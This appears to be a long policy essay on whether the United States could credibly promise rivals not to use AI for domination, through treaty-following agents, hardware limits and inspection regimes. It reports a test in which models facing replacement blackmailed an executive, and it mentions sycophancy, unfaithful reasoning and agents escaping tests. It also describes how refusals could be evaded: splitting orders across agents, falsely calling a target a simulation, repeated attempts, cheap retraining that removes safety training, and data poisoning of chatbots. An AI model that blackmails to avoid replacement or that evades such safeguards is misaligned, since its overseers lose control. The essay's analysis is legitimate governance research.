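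*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) compares two kinds of loyal agent. A law-following agent serves its user but refuses to break the law, while an "AI henchman" breaks the law whenever that serves its user. Henchmen often behave well because getting caught has consequences, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit. This good behavior would not reassure a rival worried about a decisive advantage, because it would end once the government had nothing to fear from being caught.

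In one scenario, set in 2032, a president who is losing an election orders a team of military AI agents to kill her opponent. The agents hack his self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. They also imitate the coding style of well-known foreign hacking groups, so another country might get the blame.

A soldier would have a duty to disobey that order and might leak it. O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to require AI agents to refuse such orders too, especially in government, where immunity rules often protect officials and the state from lawsuits. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) add in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* that governments should verify that agents obey the law before entrusting them with power.

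Earlier scholars mostly doubted that a computer could obey the law in general, because they assumed programmers would have to translate each rule into code. But language models can read the rules as lawyers wrote them. Developers already ask their models for something like general obedience to the law. In early 2025, for example, OpenAI's model specification required its models to comply with applicable laws.

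The idea is still at the research stage. More than forty scholars discussed it at a workshop in August 2025, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) does not claim that they agreed. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, objects that the scheme depends on lasting compliance that outsiders can verify. Without such compliance, the law could reward systems that only appear to obey.

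### Following a treaty

Domestic law would not reassure a rival much, because a state's own law may allow what the rival fears. American computer-crime law, for example, exempts authorized intelligence work. *Treaty-Following AI*, by Maas and Olasunkanmi, therefore proposes agents that would obey their users except where that would breach a particular treaty.

Two or more states would first agree on the text of a treaty. The treaty would legally bind only the states, as usual, but their AI agents would treat its text as a technical limit on what they may do, much as models now treat a developer's specification. Even a joint statement with no legal force could work if each state built its agents to follow it strictly.

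AI agents can read very long documents, so the text could be far more detailed than an ordinary treaty. It could set separate rules for individual military bases, undersea cables or data centers, and include rules that take effect only if a certain technology appears. Diplomats would still have to agree on all of it, and a longer text would give them more to disagree about.

Before accepting a goal or taking a step toward it, an agent would look for treaty provisions that might apply and consider their plausible meanings. If the text was unclear, the agent would consult other relevant law or past rulings. It would then estimate the chance that going ahead would breach the treaty, and refuse if that chance was higher than the treaty allowed. To save computing power, it might run the full analysis only in doubtful cases.

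The treaty would need to set the permitted level of risk carefully. If it let agents take any action with less than a 5 percent chance of being a breach, a hundred actions just under that limit would produce about five breaches. An agency running thousands of agents could follow the rule and still break the treaty every day.

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out the usual rules for reading treaties. An interpreter starts from the ordinary meaning of the words, in context and in light of the treaty's purpose, and considers how the parties have since applied it. That last step leaves AI agents open to manipulation. In 2025, researchers found that the Pravda network, a group of websites and social media accounts, was publishing up to 10,000 pro-Russian articles a day, probably to influence language models. Tests then found that leading chatbots repeated its false claims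 at least a third of the time. A state could use the same method to plant false evidence that all the parties tolerate a certain kind of intrusion. To prevent this, the parties could restrict their agents to an authenticated record of how each state has applied the treaty.

Bias is harder to remove. A foreign ministry's lawyers look for a defensible reading that suits their government, and Maas and Olasunkanmi expect states to want the same from their agents. Each state's agent could then read the same sentence to its own side's advantage. For his two developers, O'Keefe proposed settling every ambiguity in favor of tighter limits on the agents. States might find that harder to accept, because they would lose freedom of action whenever their diplomats drafted badly.

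The parties could also set up a tribunal of human judges to rule on real incidents and invented cases, so that agents had precedents before a crisis. Its rulings might drift from what the states thought they had agreed, and the states might then withdraw.

The deploying state would be responsible for whatever its AI agents did. Maas and Olasunkanmi want this partly to stop the agents from finding a loophole. A capable agent serving its government might reason that a treaty binds only states and those acting for them, and that the law counts the agent as neither. The treaty could close this loophole by listing the models it covers.

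The proposal applies to agents that states deploy and largely leaves private ones for later. This is a serious omission for the United States, because a treaty covering only government agents would not have applied to the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. A treaty could require each government to impose the same rules on its companies, but Congress would then have to pass a statute. Developers could also agree on common limits, though a rival would have to trust them to keep the agreement.

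### Sovereignty clauses, missing capabilities and hardware

Patell and Guest discuss a related idea, "foreclosure guarantees", which are steps that would make it very difficult or impossible for the United States to dominate its rivals later. An AI system might lack the abilities needed for domination, or have them but refuse to use them for that purpose.

The mildest approach is to add a clause to each model's specification telling it to respect other countries' sovereignty, which the United States has already promised to do in the UN Charter. Patell and Guest think such a clause would send a useful signal even if officials could get around it fairly easily. The government could strengthen it by changing specifications only through a public process, auditing any removal of the clause, and letting few people use models without it. An official who wanted to break the promise would then need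 help from more people, any of whom might object or reveal the plan.

Someone would also have to define sovereignty, since governments already disagree about whether harmless computer intrusions violate it. A clause that covered everything a foreign government calls interference would make the model useless for ordinary espionage, and no intelligence agency would accept it. But if the clause covered only threats to a state's survival, the model could still do much of the preparation for one.

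If developers removed a dangerous capability from a model, they would not have to rely on the model to refuse. A president could not order it to design a new weapon if it lacked the ability, and a thief who stole it could not use it for that either. But Patell and Guest expect dangerous abilities to emerge as systems become more generally capable, so developers would have to find and suppress them. Some can't be separated from useful ones. For example, a model that can find software flaws for engineers to fix can also find them for attackers.

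Limits could be built into the chips instead. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, are proposed mechanisms that would make AI chips enforce agreed rules about what runs on them. If a government retrained its model, the limits would still apply when it tried to run the new version. The technology doesn't exist yet, and a 2025 estimate that Patell and Guest cite put it several years away. It would probably also be easier for chips to check how much computing a job uses than what a trained model can do.

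Patell and Guest extend the idea to weapons. They borrow the engineer Eric Drexler's concept of an active shield, a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack. An imperfect shield might still help if it usually worked in defense and usually failed in a first strike. They also describe a system that would destroy or lock important American assets if it detected an American first strike. A false alarm could be disastrous, and they acknowledge that such mechanisms are far outside normal national security policy.

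### How well models follow written rules

Every proposal that relies on refusal needs a model that understands the rule and obeys it under pressure. The evidence that models can understand rules is stronger than the evidence that they will obey them under pressure. *Treaty-Following AI* describes an experiment in which researchers anonymously entered AI-written briefs in the 2025 Jessup competition, a leading contest where students argue a fictional case in international law. The briefs earned average to superior scores, some of them nearly perfect. Judges praised their organization and clarity but found the legal analysis weaker.

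The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found a less visible weakness when they asked chatbots about customary international law, which comes from what states do and believe they are bound to do. The chatbots described the correct method and gave plausible answers. But when pressed, they turned out to have searched the general literature, including reports by nonprofit groups, instead of examining what states had done. A model that reaches the right answer this way may get the next case wrong, particularly if nobody has written about it.

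*Law-Following AI* cites OpenAI's tests of GPT-4.5, published in early 2025, as evidence on obedience. Depending on the test, the model refused 85 to 99 percent of the requests it should have refused, but complied with only 71 to 85 percent of those it should have accepted. Developers have to balance these two kinds of error, because a model that refuses too much is of little use to the agency that bought it.

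Agents with goals of their own did worse. In June 2025, Anthropic reported tests of 16 leading models working as assistants in fictional companies. In one scenario, a model facing replacement could read emails revealing an executive's affair, and models from several developers used the affair for blackmail. In one version, explicit instructions against such conduct reduced the rate of blackmail from 96 percent to 37 percent. The scenario was designed to leave the model few other options, so these rates don't predict everyday conduct, but they show that a clear written prohibition can fail more than a third of the time when it conflicts with a goal.

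People can also steer AI agents into misconduct. In experiments that *Treaty-Following AI* cites, people who delegated a task to an AI agent found ways to make it cheat without telling it exactly what to do, and AI agents complied with requests to cheat much more often than human agents did.

These results come from models several generations old, and newer ones reason much better. But the capable models of 2026 still broke out of their tests, so greater ability has not made models reliably obedient. None of these experiments tested the case that matters most to a rival, in which a government orders its own agent to breach a treaty.

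### An order to enter a power grid

Suppose two states agree that neither will use AI agents to enter the control systems of the other's power grid. Some years later, an official in one state orders an agent to get into the rival's grid and leave a hidden way back in, in case of war. If everything works, the agent finds the provision, sees no reading that would allow the intrusion and refuses. The rival is safer than if the order had gone to a human hacker who obeyed for fear of losing his job.

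The official still has other options. The simplest is to use an agent the treaty doesn't cover, such as a private contractor's agent or an old model nobody put on the list.

He could also disguise the order by dividing it among several agents. One might map the utility's internet addresses, another might write a program that opens a certain type of industrial controller, and a third might deliver a file. Maas and Olasunkanmi warn that each agent might judge its own part lawful even if it recognized that the combined result was not. Adding agents to check the work might not solve this, because in some experiments models abandoned correct answers after hearing other models' arguments. The official might instead tell the agent that the grid was a simulation. After this year's accidents, developers can hardly assume that an agent will be able to tell a simulated grid from a real one.

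Even if the agent sees the whole plan, it still has to interpret the treaty. The official could claim that the rival is about to attack and that the intrusion is self-defense. He could also point out that he wants access only to the utility's billing system, which is connected to the controls. Developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers, which can teach models to tell users what they want to hear. The agent may therefore accept a weak argument from its own government. Its written reasoning might not reveal this, because models sometimes give a tidy explanation for a decision they reached in another way.

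The official could also keep trying. If the agent refused 99 percent of the time and each attempt were independent, the official would have about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts. If it refused 99.9 percent of the time, the chance would still be almost 10 percent. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, and an official who learned from each refusal would probably do better. Patell and Guest note that users have often got AI systems to do things their developers tried to prevent.

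A government that holds a model's weights can retrain a copy until it stops refusing. In 2023, researchers removed most of the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 chat models for less than $200. Retraining a frontier model would cost more, but any state able to run one could afford it. A company that kept the weights on its own computers could refuse to help, but the Pentagon already has Claude models that Anthropic cannot monitor or switch off.

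The official could also leave the last step to people. The government's AI agents may have spent months looking for flaws in its own grid, which the treaty allows, and the rival's grid may use the same equipment. Human hackers could then use those flaws to attack the rival. Patell and Guest make the same point about research in general. An AI system that refused to help with weapons could still contribute to physics, materials science or software that made better weapons possible. A ban broad enough to prevent this would also block much of the research governments want AI to do.

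If the rival eventually found the hidden way in, it would struggle to tell an agent's bad interpretation of the treaty from a deliberate breach.

### What the safeguard is worth to a rival

The illustrative formula for several holders can show how much the risk depends on who can remove the safeguard. Suppose a single state project carries a 10 percent chance that the government chooses to exploit its lead and a 2 percent chance of unauthorized harm, and that treaty-following agents cut the second figure to 0.5 percent. The remaining risk then depends on how often a government set on exploitation could get the capability anyway.

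| Safeguard | Chance that the government gets the capability anyway | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 11.8% |
| One the government can remove | 100% | 10.5% |
| One that stops the government half the time | 50% | 5.5% |
| One that nobody can remove or get around | 0% | 0.5% |

All the inputs are invented. They suggest that a safeguard the government could remove would mostly protect against accidents and disobedient officials, as coded locks do for nuclear weapons. A safeguard would reassure a rival that distrusts the government itself only if the government couldn't remove it and the rival could confirm that.

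Even a removable safeguard may delay a breach. If retraining took weeks and involved many people, a leader could not break the promise on impulse, and a rival with good spies might get a warning. The safeguard would do much less against a leader who had planned the breach for months.

### The successor problem

The safeguard must also carry over to each new model. AI systems already help to develop their successors, and Patell and Guest point out that an agent that would never enter a foreign grid could help to build one that would. They consider a rule that each generation must refuse to work on a successor unless the successor has the same guarantee, including the same rule about its own successors.

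If each generation of models passed on the guarantee intact 95 percent of the time, the chance that it survived ten generations would be only about 60 percent. Developers now release new models every few months, so ten generations could pass within one presidential term. Human engineers could also build a successor without the model's help, though perhaps more slowly.

*Treaty-Following AI* raises a further difficulty. The current model might need wide access to a government's networks and authority over its research to make sure that every later model complied. Few governments would grant this, and granting it would be dangerous if the model turned out to have goals its developers hadn't intended.

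### Rules nobody can change

The safeguard that would most reassure a rival would also be the hardest to correct. Patell and Guest note that researchers often consider the ability to change an AI system's goals necessary for preventing accidents. A guarantee that passed unaltered from one generation of systems to the next would deliberately suppress that ability.

Building a promise into AI systems could also make bad rules permanent. A clause protecting every existing government would protect one that was massacring its own people. A ban on entering foreign power grids might stop an agent from shutting down an attack launched from inside one. Drafters would also make mistakes, and agents would keep enforcing them. The same technology would let a leader write his own hold on power into his country's AI systems, a danger that Patell and Guest describe more generally as locking in malicious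 principles.

States could settle for rules that are hard but not impossible to change. Maas and Olasunkanmi see a tribunal partly as protection against being stuck with a text written at one time, because its judges could revise their rulings. The two states could also arrange that neither could change the agents' rules without the other's consent, but they could still agree on rules that suited them at everyone else's expense.

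Many treaties include a right to withdraw after a period of notice. Such a right would leave the government more freedom, but the notice would help a rival only if the rival could use the time to catch up or strengthen its defenses. A rival facing a decisive advantage might be able to do neither.

Two rival governments could agree that each can always switch off its own agents but needs the other's consent to retrain them. Each could then respond to an accident without gaining a new weapon. This would work only if neither had a spare copy of the weights, which would be very hard for its rival to verify.

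## What could a rival check?

A government that promises restraint for its companies, agencies and AI systems asks its rival to trust all of them. The rival needs less trust if it can see whether they comply. Washington might pledge, for example, that nobody will use an American AI model to attack Chinese infrastructure. Researchers have begun to work out how one state could check promises of this kind.

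### Known systems and hidden ones

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a state must confirm both that its rival's declared systems are what the rival claims and that the rival has no others. The first check is worth little without the second, because the rival could show inspectors a compliant model and keep a noncompliant one elsewhere.

For declared systems, inspectors would confirm that each model came from the training its developer reported, then test whether it has the properties the agreement requires. To rule out undeclared systems, they would account for all computing done in known data centers and search for hidden data centers.

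The scheme covers only work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months, which would include training a frontier model.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose tracking chips instead of looking for secret data centers. The institute is a nonprofit that warns of catastrophe from AI. Only a few factories make advanced chips, so inspectors could count the chips there and follow them. Secret data centers may be hard to find, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites. According to Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, the quickest frontier data center so far took about four months to build, so an inspector who came once a year could miss one.

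Even an imperfect check can change a rival's decision. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 25 percent chance that the other side is secretly cheating, and would attack if the chance were above 20 percent. If a check that catches cheating half the time finds nothing, the rival should lower its estimate to about 14 percent, so it waits. Three independent checks of the same quality, all clean, would lower it to 4 percent. If one well-organized deception could defeat all three, the second and third would add nothing to the first, leaving the estimate at 14 percent.

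A check that finds no violation also shows only that a state is complying now. The state could still break its promise next year, so regular checks mostly serve to warn a rival.

### The six layers

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways of checking, which they call layers.

| Layer | How it would work | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep a protected record of what they run | Some features exist, but a determined state could probably defeat them |
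| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Needs new devices and methods |
| Analog sensors | Meters record physical signs such as power use, and trusted computers check the declared work | Needs new devices and methods |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations through a protected channel | Could start soon |
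| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Each state spies on the other | Already available |

Baker and colleagues think that each of the six layers, if fully developed, could verify compliance by itself. They expect that a determined state could get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The other three need little new technology, but their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. The same loyal staff could defeat both the whistleblower program and the interviews, so these two layers are less independent than they look.

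Scher and Thiergart also think most methods need years of research. The one exception they see is letting foreign inspectors into data centers to count chips and install cameras. Governments already admit inspectors to chemical plants, and they could begin doing much the same for data centers immediately if they were willing.

A rival relying on checks built into chips would have to trust whoever made the chips. Beijing would have to trust American-designed chips to report accurately on American companies, and Washington would have the same problem with Chinese chips.

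Several of the methods are steps toward what researchers call compute accounting. A data center keeps a register of its work, and inspectors verify as much of it as they can, then check whether the unverified remainder is large enough to hide a violation.

A center with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If a rule forbids training runs of more than 10^26 operations, and each chip does 1.8 × 10^18 useful operations an hour, a forbidden run needs about 56 million chip-hours. If inspectors verify 95 percent of the center's work, it would need more than 15 months to hide a forbidden run in the remaining 3.6 million chip-hours a month. Fifteen such centers working together could do it in about a month, which is why Scher and Thiergart worry about training spread over many sites.

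The same remainder equals 5,000 chips running continuously. That is enough for 100 copies of a frontier model if each copy needs 50 chips, and each copy can serve several agents at once. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. An accounting system that would reveal a secret training run could therefore miss a serious cyberattack.

### Testing the infrastructure pledge

Beijing would want an American developer to list all its models and prove that each refuses to attack Chinese infrastructure. The two sides could test the models inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that runs only code both have approved and doesn't reveal either side's secrets to the other. Scher and Thiergart expect simple versions of this method soon, but doubt that today's chips could withstand a state's hackers.

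The pledge would also be hard to check, because a realistic test would need realistic Chinese targets. Beijing would have to give an American laboratory details of its power grid or accept a less informative test on an imaginary one. The developer could also retrain the model after the test, so inspectors would need to confirm that the weights in use are the ones they tested, and repeat this for each new version. Anthropic, which has accused seven Chinese companies of misusing Claude, is unlikely to welcome Chinese officials as inspectors. Inspectors from a third country might be easier to accept.

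A cloud provider rents out chips and may run models for thousands of customers. Beijing would need to know who runs which model and for what. Scher and Thiergart call this kind of monitoring difficult because inspectors must know about every running copy. One approach they find promising is to guard a model's weights so they can't leave the data center, and watch that center closely. This could work for closed models, but anyone can run an open model elsewhere.

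Even a complete record might not show a rival how a model's output was used. If a model finds a flaw in an industrial controller, the log looks the same whether the customer is a utility repairing its equipment or a contractor preparing an attack. Inspectors would have to trace the result to whoever used it. Banks and hospitals that use the same provider would object to a foreign government reading their records.

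The check fails most completely at a classified government site. Anthropic can't see what the Pentagon asks its Claude models to do, and no American administration is likely to show Beijing what it withholds from the supplier. Baker and colleagues favor methods that protect secrets, so in principle a device vetted by both sides could report only whether forbidden work had taken place. Engineers would first have to develop a way for the device to recognize an attack, and the Pentagon would have to allow a partly Chinese device into its most secret computer rooms. Satellite pictures could give Beijing an idea of a site's size and power supply but not its purpose, and a site too small to attract attention could hold enough chips for an attack.

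If an agent were already at work in a Chinese network, Beijing would see only the traffic reaching that network. To decide whether the pledge had failed, it would need to identify the model, the person who ran it and the instructions it received. A developer could keep a signed record of every agent's actions and hand over the relevant part after an incident, which would help an innocent company clear itself. But an attacker would use a copy that kept no records, and Beijing could not tell from a missing record whether the pledge had failed or a criminal had used a downloaded model.

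If Washington promised that no American company would train a model above a certain size, inspectors could check by counting chips and chip-hours. But Washington can't enforce such a limit without a new statute, and the companies would resist it. A government can much more easily promise not to attack, but others would have a much harder time observing whether it kept that promise.

Governments might accept deeper inspections if they were frightened enough. Finke argues that states let in nuclear inspectors partly because their leaders believed nuclear war would be unacceptable. He quotes an estimate, attributed to President Kennedy, that the Cuban missile crisis had at least a one-in-three chance of ending in nuclear war. Few leaders have spoken of AI as a comparable danger.

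### Companies and secret state projects

Without any agreement, a rival can still learn a good deal about private developers, because they need customers, investors and staff.

| Evidence | Private developer | Secret state project |
|---|---|---|
| Products | Anyone can test a released model | Outsiders have no access |
| Publications | Papers and safety reports, with many details left out | None, though a sudden silence may be a clue |
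| Staff movement | Engineers change employers and talk to colleagues | Security clearances and often travel limits |
| Whistleblowers | Can go to regulators, courts or the press | Risk prison if they reveal classified information |
| Finances | Listed companies report their spending | Governments can hide the budget |
| Legal secrecy | Trade-secret law protects methods | Classification can also hide the project's existence |

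A rival can use released products to estimate the American lead. In September, Trump claimed that the United States was ahead of China by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Finke uses a figure of about seven months. A Chinese official can test both countries' public models and judge which figure is closer, but can't test models that companies keep to themselves, such as the one OpenAI blamed for most of the Hugging Face attack.

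A rival could use financial reports to make a rough estimate of how much computing Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft are building, because the companies must tell shareholders how much they spend on equipment. But the reports don't list what each model can do, and American securities rules let companies leave out classified information.

A rival can detect a secret state project when its researchers stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb. This clue would be weaker for AI. Companies already withhold technical details to stay ahead of competitors, so a researcher who stops publishing may only have joined one of them.

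A secret project is also more likely to be exposed if more people work on it. If each member had an independent 0.1 percent chance of exposing it in a given year, a project with 1,000 staff would have a 63 percent chance of exposure that year, and one with 50 staff would have about a 5 percent chance.

American suspicions of China show how hard it is to prove that a hidden project doesn't exist. Chinese officials emphasize practical uses of AI over artificial general intelligence, usually meaning a system that can do any intellectual task a person can. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, told the Los Angeles Times that people in his field wonder whether this emphasis is a trick to conceal a program "hidden in the mountains somewhere." The newspaper reported that most insiders believe Beijing's stated strategy is genuine. Leaders of China's top AI laboratories have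 also complained openly about their shortage of computing power. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden, interprets those complaints differently, and thinks China is behind because it can't keep up.

Much of this evidence comes from Chinese engineers speaking freely, and the Chinese government's new limits on their travel will probably reduce it. The US government would then know less about Chinese companies and might become more afraid of them.

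### Outside evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI has since agreed to give four evaluators, including METR, extensive access to its models.

Embedded evaluators could help with the first task, confirming that a known system is as described. Someone who works at a developer for months can compare a safety report with the model itself and see unreleased systems. METR's investigators had only six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack.

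But the arrangement is of little use to Beijing. It is voluntary, and the companies choose the evaluators and can end it. An American nonprofit has no duty to report to a foreign government, and Washington might forbid it to do so. An evaluator at OpenAI's offices also wouldn't see what the Pentagon does with a model after delivery.

The evaluators may be more useful for testing inspection methods. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programs, including voluntary ones at companies, to find out whether inspectors can check a model without leaking its secrets. If an evaluator could do this reliably for several years, the two governments would have a tested method to negotiate over. They could then consider using evaluators from a country they both trusted.

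### The incident channel and the November talks

Washington and Beijing have agreed on a way to tell each other when something goes wrong, a more modest step than inspections. At earlier talks in Geneva in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls, four participants told the Los Angeles Times. That November in Peru, the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Talks about an emergency channel resumed before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, after the arrival of Mythos alarmed both governments.

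At their September summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to create the channel and to hold a dialogue on AI by November. The White House calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after Trump's preferred name for the technology. The announcement gave no starting date for the channel and did not specify which incidents would count or what information each side would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Trump also said of America's AI technology that he was "not looking to open it up" to China.

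The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the plans in a speech in New York on November 10. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems." He expected the governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of them. He added that they should have "no illusions" about their differences.

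Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on November 19. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump announced the next day that they would create "joint guardrails" on AI, but gave no details of content or timing. Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military operations using AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese account was more general. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer communication about AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control.

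It isn't clear whether officials also held a session of the dialogue itself in November, or whether the channel is working. The leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

The military rule Bessent described would reduce the danger of an accidental war if both sides followed it, but a rival could hardly check whether the other side did. An officer who spends ten seconds approving a list of targets chosen by AI is involved in the attack, but from the outside it looks the same as an attack with no human involved. The rule also doesn't cover companies' agents, and it would permit an attack on Chinese infrastructure if a human ordered it.

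The channel is closer to workable, but Triolo told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that both countries would first need rules requiring their major AI companies to report serious incidents. The governments could then agree on when one must notify the other, and would probably need technical staff to run the system. No US federal law requires such reports yet, so Washington could learn of an escaped agent from the press. Beijing can demand reports more easily, though it seems to have learned of the alleged leaks at DeepSeek and Moonshot only from Anthropic's accusations.

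OpenAI emailed Australia about the Medicare breach at least 29 days after recording it. A law requiring a report within three days would have removed most of that delay, but only better monitoring could have shortened the weeks before OpenAI recorded the breach.

Experts disagree on what should trigger a notice. Triolo thinks one likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other online resources in either country, which would cover a case like Medicare. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that accidentally shuts down a hospital. Chan's threshold would produce fewer notices and reveal less about each country's companies. But a rival that discovered a smaller intrusion on its own would get no explanation and might suspect spying.

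Governments will also hesitate to report incidents that expose a weakness or a new capability. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful in tense periods, but that how long it lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

The timing of a notice affects how much the other side should believe it. If a government says an intrusion was an accident only after the victim has found it, the claim may just be an excuse. The claim is easier to believe if the government reports an intrusion the victim has not noticed, since a spy agency would rather keep its access. OpenAI's email to Australia was late, but it reported an intrusion that the victim had not noticed.

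## Does state control make the promise more or less believable?

A rival that can check so little will judge an American promise partly by who controls the technology. Private companies control it now. The government could gain more control by running its own project, taking over a company, or passing laws that let officials command developers. Any of these would make it easier for Washington to either keep its promise or break it.

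### The case for state control

The argument that state control makes the promise easier to believe rests on four premises:

1. Any holder can break the promise, so fewer holders mean fewer ways for it to fail.
2. Officials and soldiers have to obey orders, while a company can refuse them or go to court.
3. If a state agency breaks the promise, the government can't blame a private company.
4. A government with one project has no domestic competitor to beat, so it can afford to slow down.

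The strongest argument that state control makes the promise more believable is that it makes blame easier to assign. International law treats an agency's acts as the state's even when the agency disobeys orders, so under state control, a country holding American assets as collateral would not have to work out whether a company had acted alone.

Having fewer holders may help less than it seems. Forethought, a research nonprofit that studies the arrival of advanced AI, compares one Western project to build artificial general intelligence with several in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson. Some weak points, such as separate security systems, increase with the number of projects. Others increase with the number of people and buildings, so one very large project could be less secure than several smaller ones. State employees can also disobey,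 as the Kwantung Army did.

Hadshar and Davidson also doubt that a merger would remove all the pressure to hurry. Teams inside one project might compete, and regulation could slow private developers without a merger. Competition sometimes makes companies more careful, because they examine one another's systems and publish safety research to look responsible. A single American project would also still be racing China. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project for "racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence. A project with that purpose would have little freedom to slow down.

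In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected the government to take charge of building superintelligence and wanted it to gain a clear lead. The United States could then guarantee that it would not interfere in China's affairs, and share the peaceful benefits, if China accepted limits on the technology's spread. A government in charge of every American holder of the technology could make that offer more easily than a president who had to persuade several companies. But Aschenbrenner would make the offer once China knew it could not win, when the United States would have least to lose by breaking its promise.

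### The power to bind is the power to release

*Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), by the economist Douglass North and the political scientist Barry Weingast, argues that lenders trusted the English crown's promises more after the revolution of 1688 because it had less power to break them. Seventeenth-century English kings borrowed money and didn't always repay it. In 1672 Charles II suspended most payments to his bankers, who had little hope of help from judges he could dismiss. After the revolution, Parliament controlled taxes and judges gained protection from dismissal. The government's debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697.

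The evidence is more mixed than this summary suggests. In *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt*, Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh (2006) found that British interest rates stayed high and unstable for decades after the Glorious Revolution and moved mostly with wars. Limits on a ruler may therefore earn trust only slowly.

Weingast wrote in *The Economic Role of Political Institutions* (1995) that a government strong enough to enforce contracts is also strong enough to take its citizens' wealth. The parallel argument for AI is that a government can hold companies to a promise only if it has authority over them, and the same authority lets it lift the restriction or order the companies to do the opposite. A rival fears both the companies' accidents and the government's decisions, so giving the government more authority reduces the first fear but increases the second.

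The second step is too strong, because the power to forbid need not include the power to command. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut down a private reactor, but in normal times it can't order the owner to make material for bombs. An AI law could likewise let officials stop a training run but not demand the model. But if Congress declares war or a national emergency, American nuclear law lets the commission take back nuclear material and order a licensed plant to operate. A rival would look for a similar clause in any AI law, and would wonder how fast Congress could add one.

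The comparison with English debt is also imperfect, because lenders had influence in Parliament, which gave the body that limited the king a reason to protect them. China has no representation in Congress. American checks on government protect China only if the people who exercise them also oppose dominating other countries, or fear what a government with that much power would do to Americans.

### Refusal, secrecy and suspicion

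State ownership would remove the companies' power to refuse. That power protects a rival most when only one company has the capability. Engineers could still quit a state project, but secrecy laws would make it risky to explain why they quit.

A secret project would also produce few of the products, papers and job moves from which rivals learn about private developers. But inspectors might find an openly declared project easier to watch than a company that uses the same model for military work and customer service. Katzke and Futerman think a project to build superintelligence would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and would have few links to the rest of the economy, two conditions under which arms inspections have worked before. The government would have to admit inspectors, though, and it would be least willing to do so if it thought the project could win a war.

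Rivals may also take a state project for a weapons program and, as Katzke and Futerman warn, threaten or attack it. Some Chinese analysts already see American companies this way. According to Triolo in The Cairo Review, they take the Pentagon's fight with Anthropic and the placement of Anthropic engineers at the National Security Agency as proof that Washington won't let a company's values override its idea of national security. He thinks this impression has also been strengthened by a former director of the agency joining OpenAI's board and by company leaders comparing AI to nuclear weapons. American analysts similarly judge that Beijing has nationalized its developers in all but name.

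If Beijing already believes that the state directs the companies, a formal takeover would change its estimate less than Katzke and Futerman fear. A takeover could still matter a great deal, because it would settle any remaining doubt in Beijing and give officials who favored an attack a specific date to cite.

### The debate over a single Western project

Hadshar and Davidson think the effect of a merger on the race with China is unclear. Pooling all Western computing power would probably speed up American work. A larger lead could reduce the pressure to race, because the United States could pause later and still be ahead. But China might merge its own projects and move just as fast. It might also try to slow the Americans down, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. Bureaucracy could also slow the United States. And a government that had justified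 the merger as a way of beating China would find it politically harder to stop.

The effect on the risk of theft is just as hard to predict. A single project would probably have better security, with help from the intelligence agencies, but it would also be a more attractive target. China might try to steal the model earlier and with more resources.

Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that a merger would intensify the race with China and be "probably net bad" overall, mainly because it would concentrate power. They stress how uncertain this is, and say that no one should be very confident that a merger would be good.

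Their argument about power at home also applies to promises made abroad, though they don't make that connection. Designers could give a single project outside checks, such as limits on its legal powers or a duty to let other companies sell its services. But these checks would depend on policy, whereas competitors limit one another by trying to survive. In the paper, they ask what would stop a project from ignoring its checks once it had huge power. A foreign government would ask the same about a project's promise to leave it alone.

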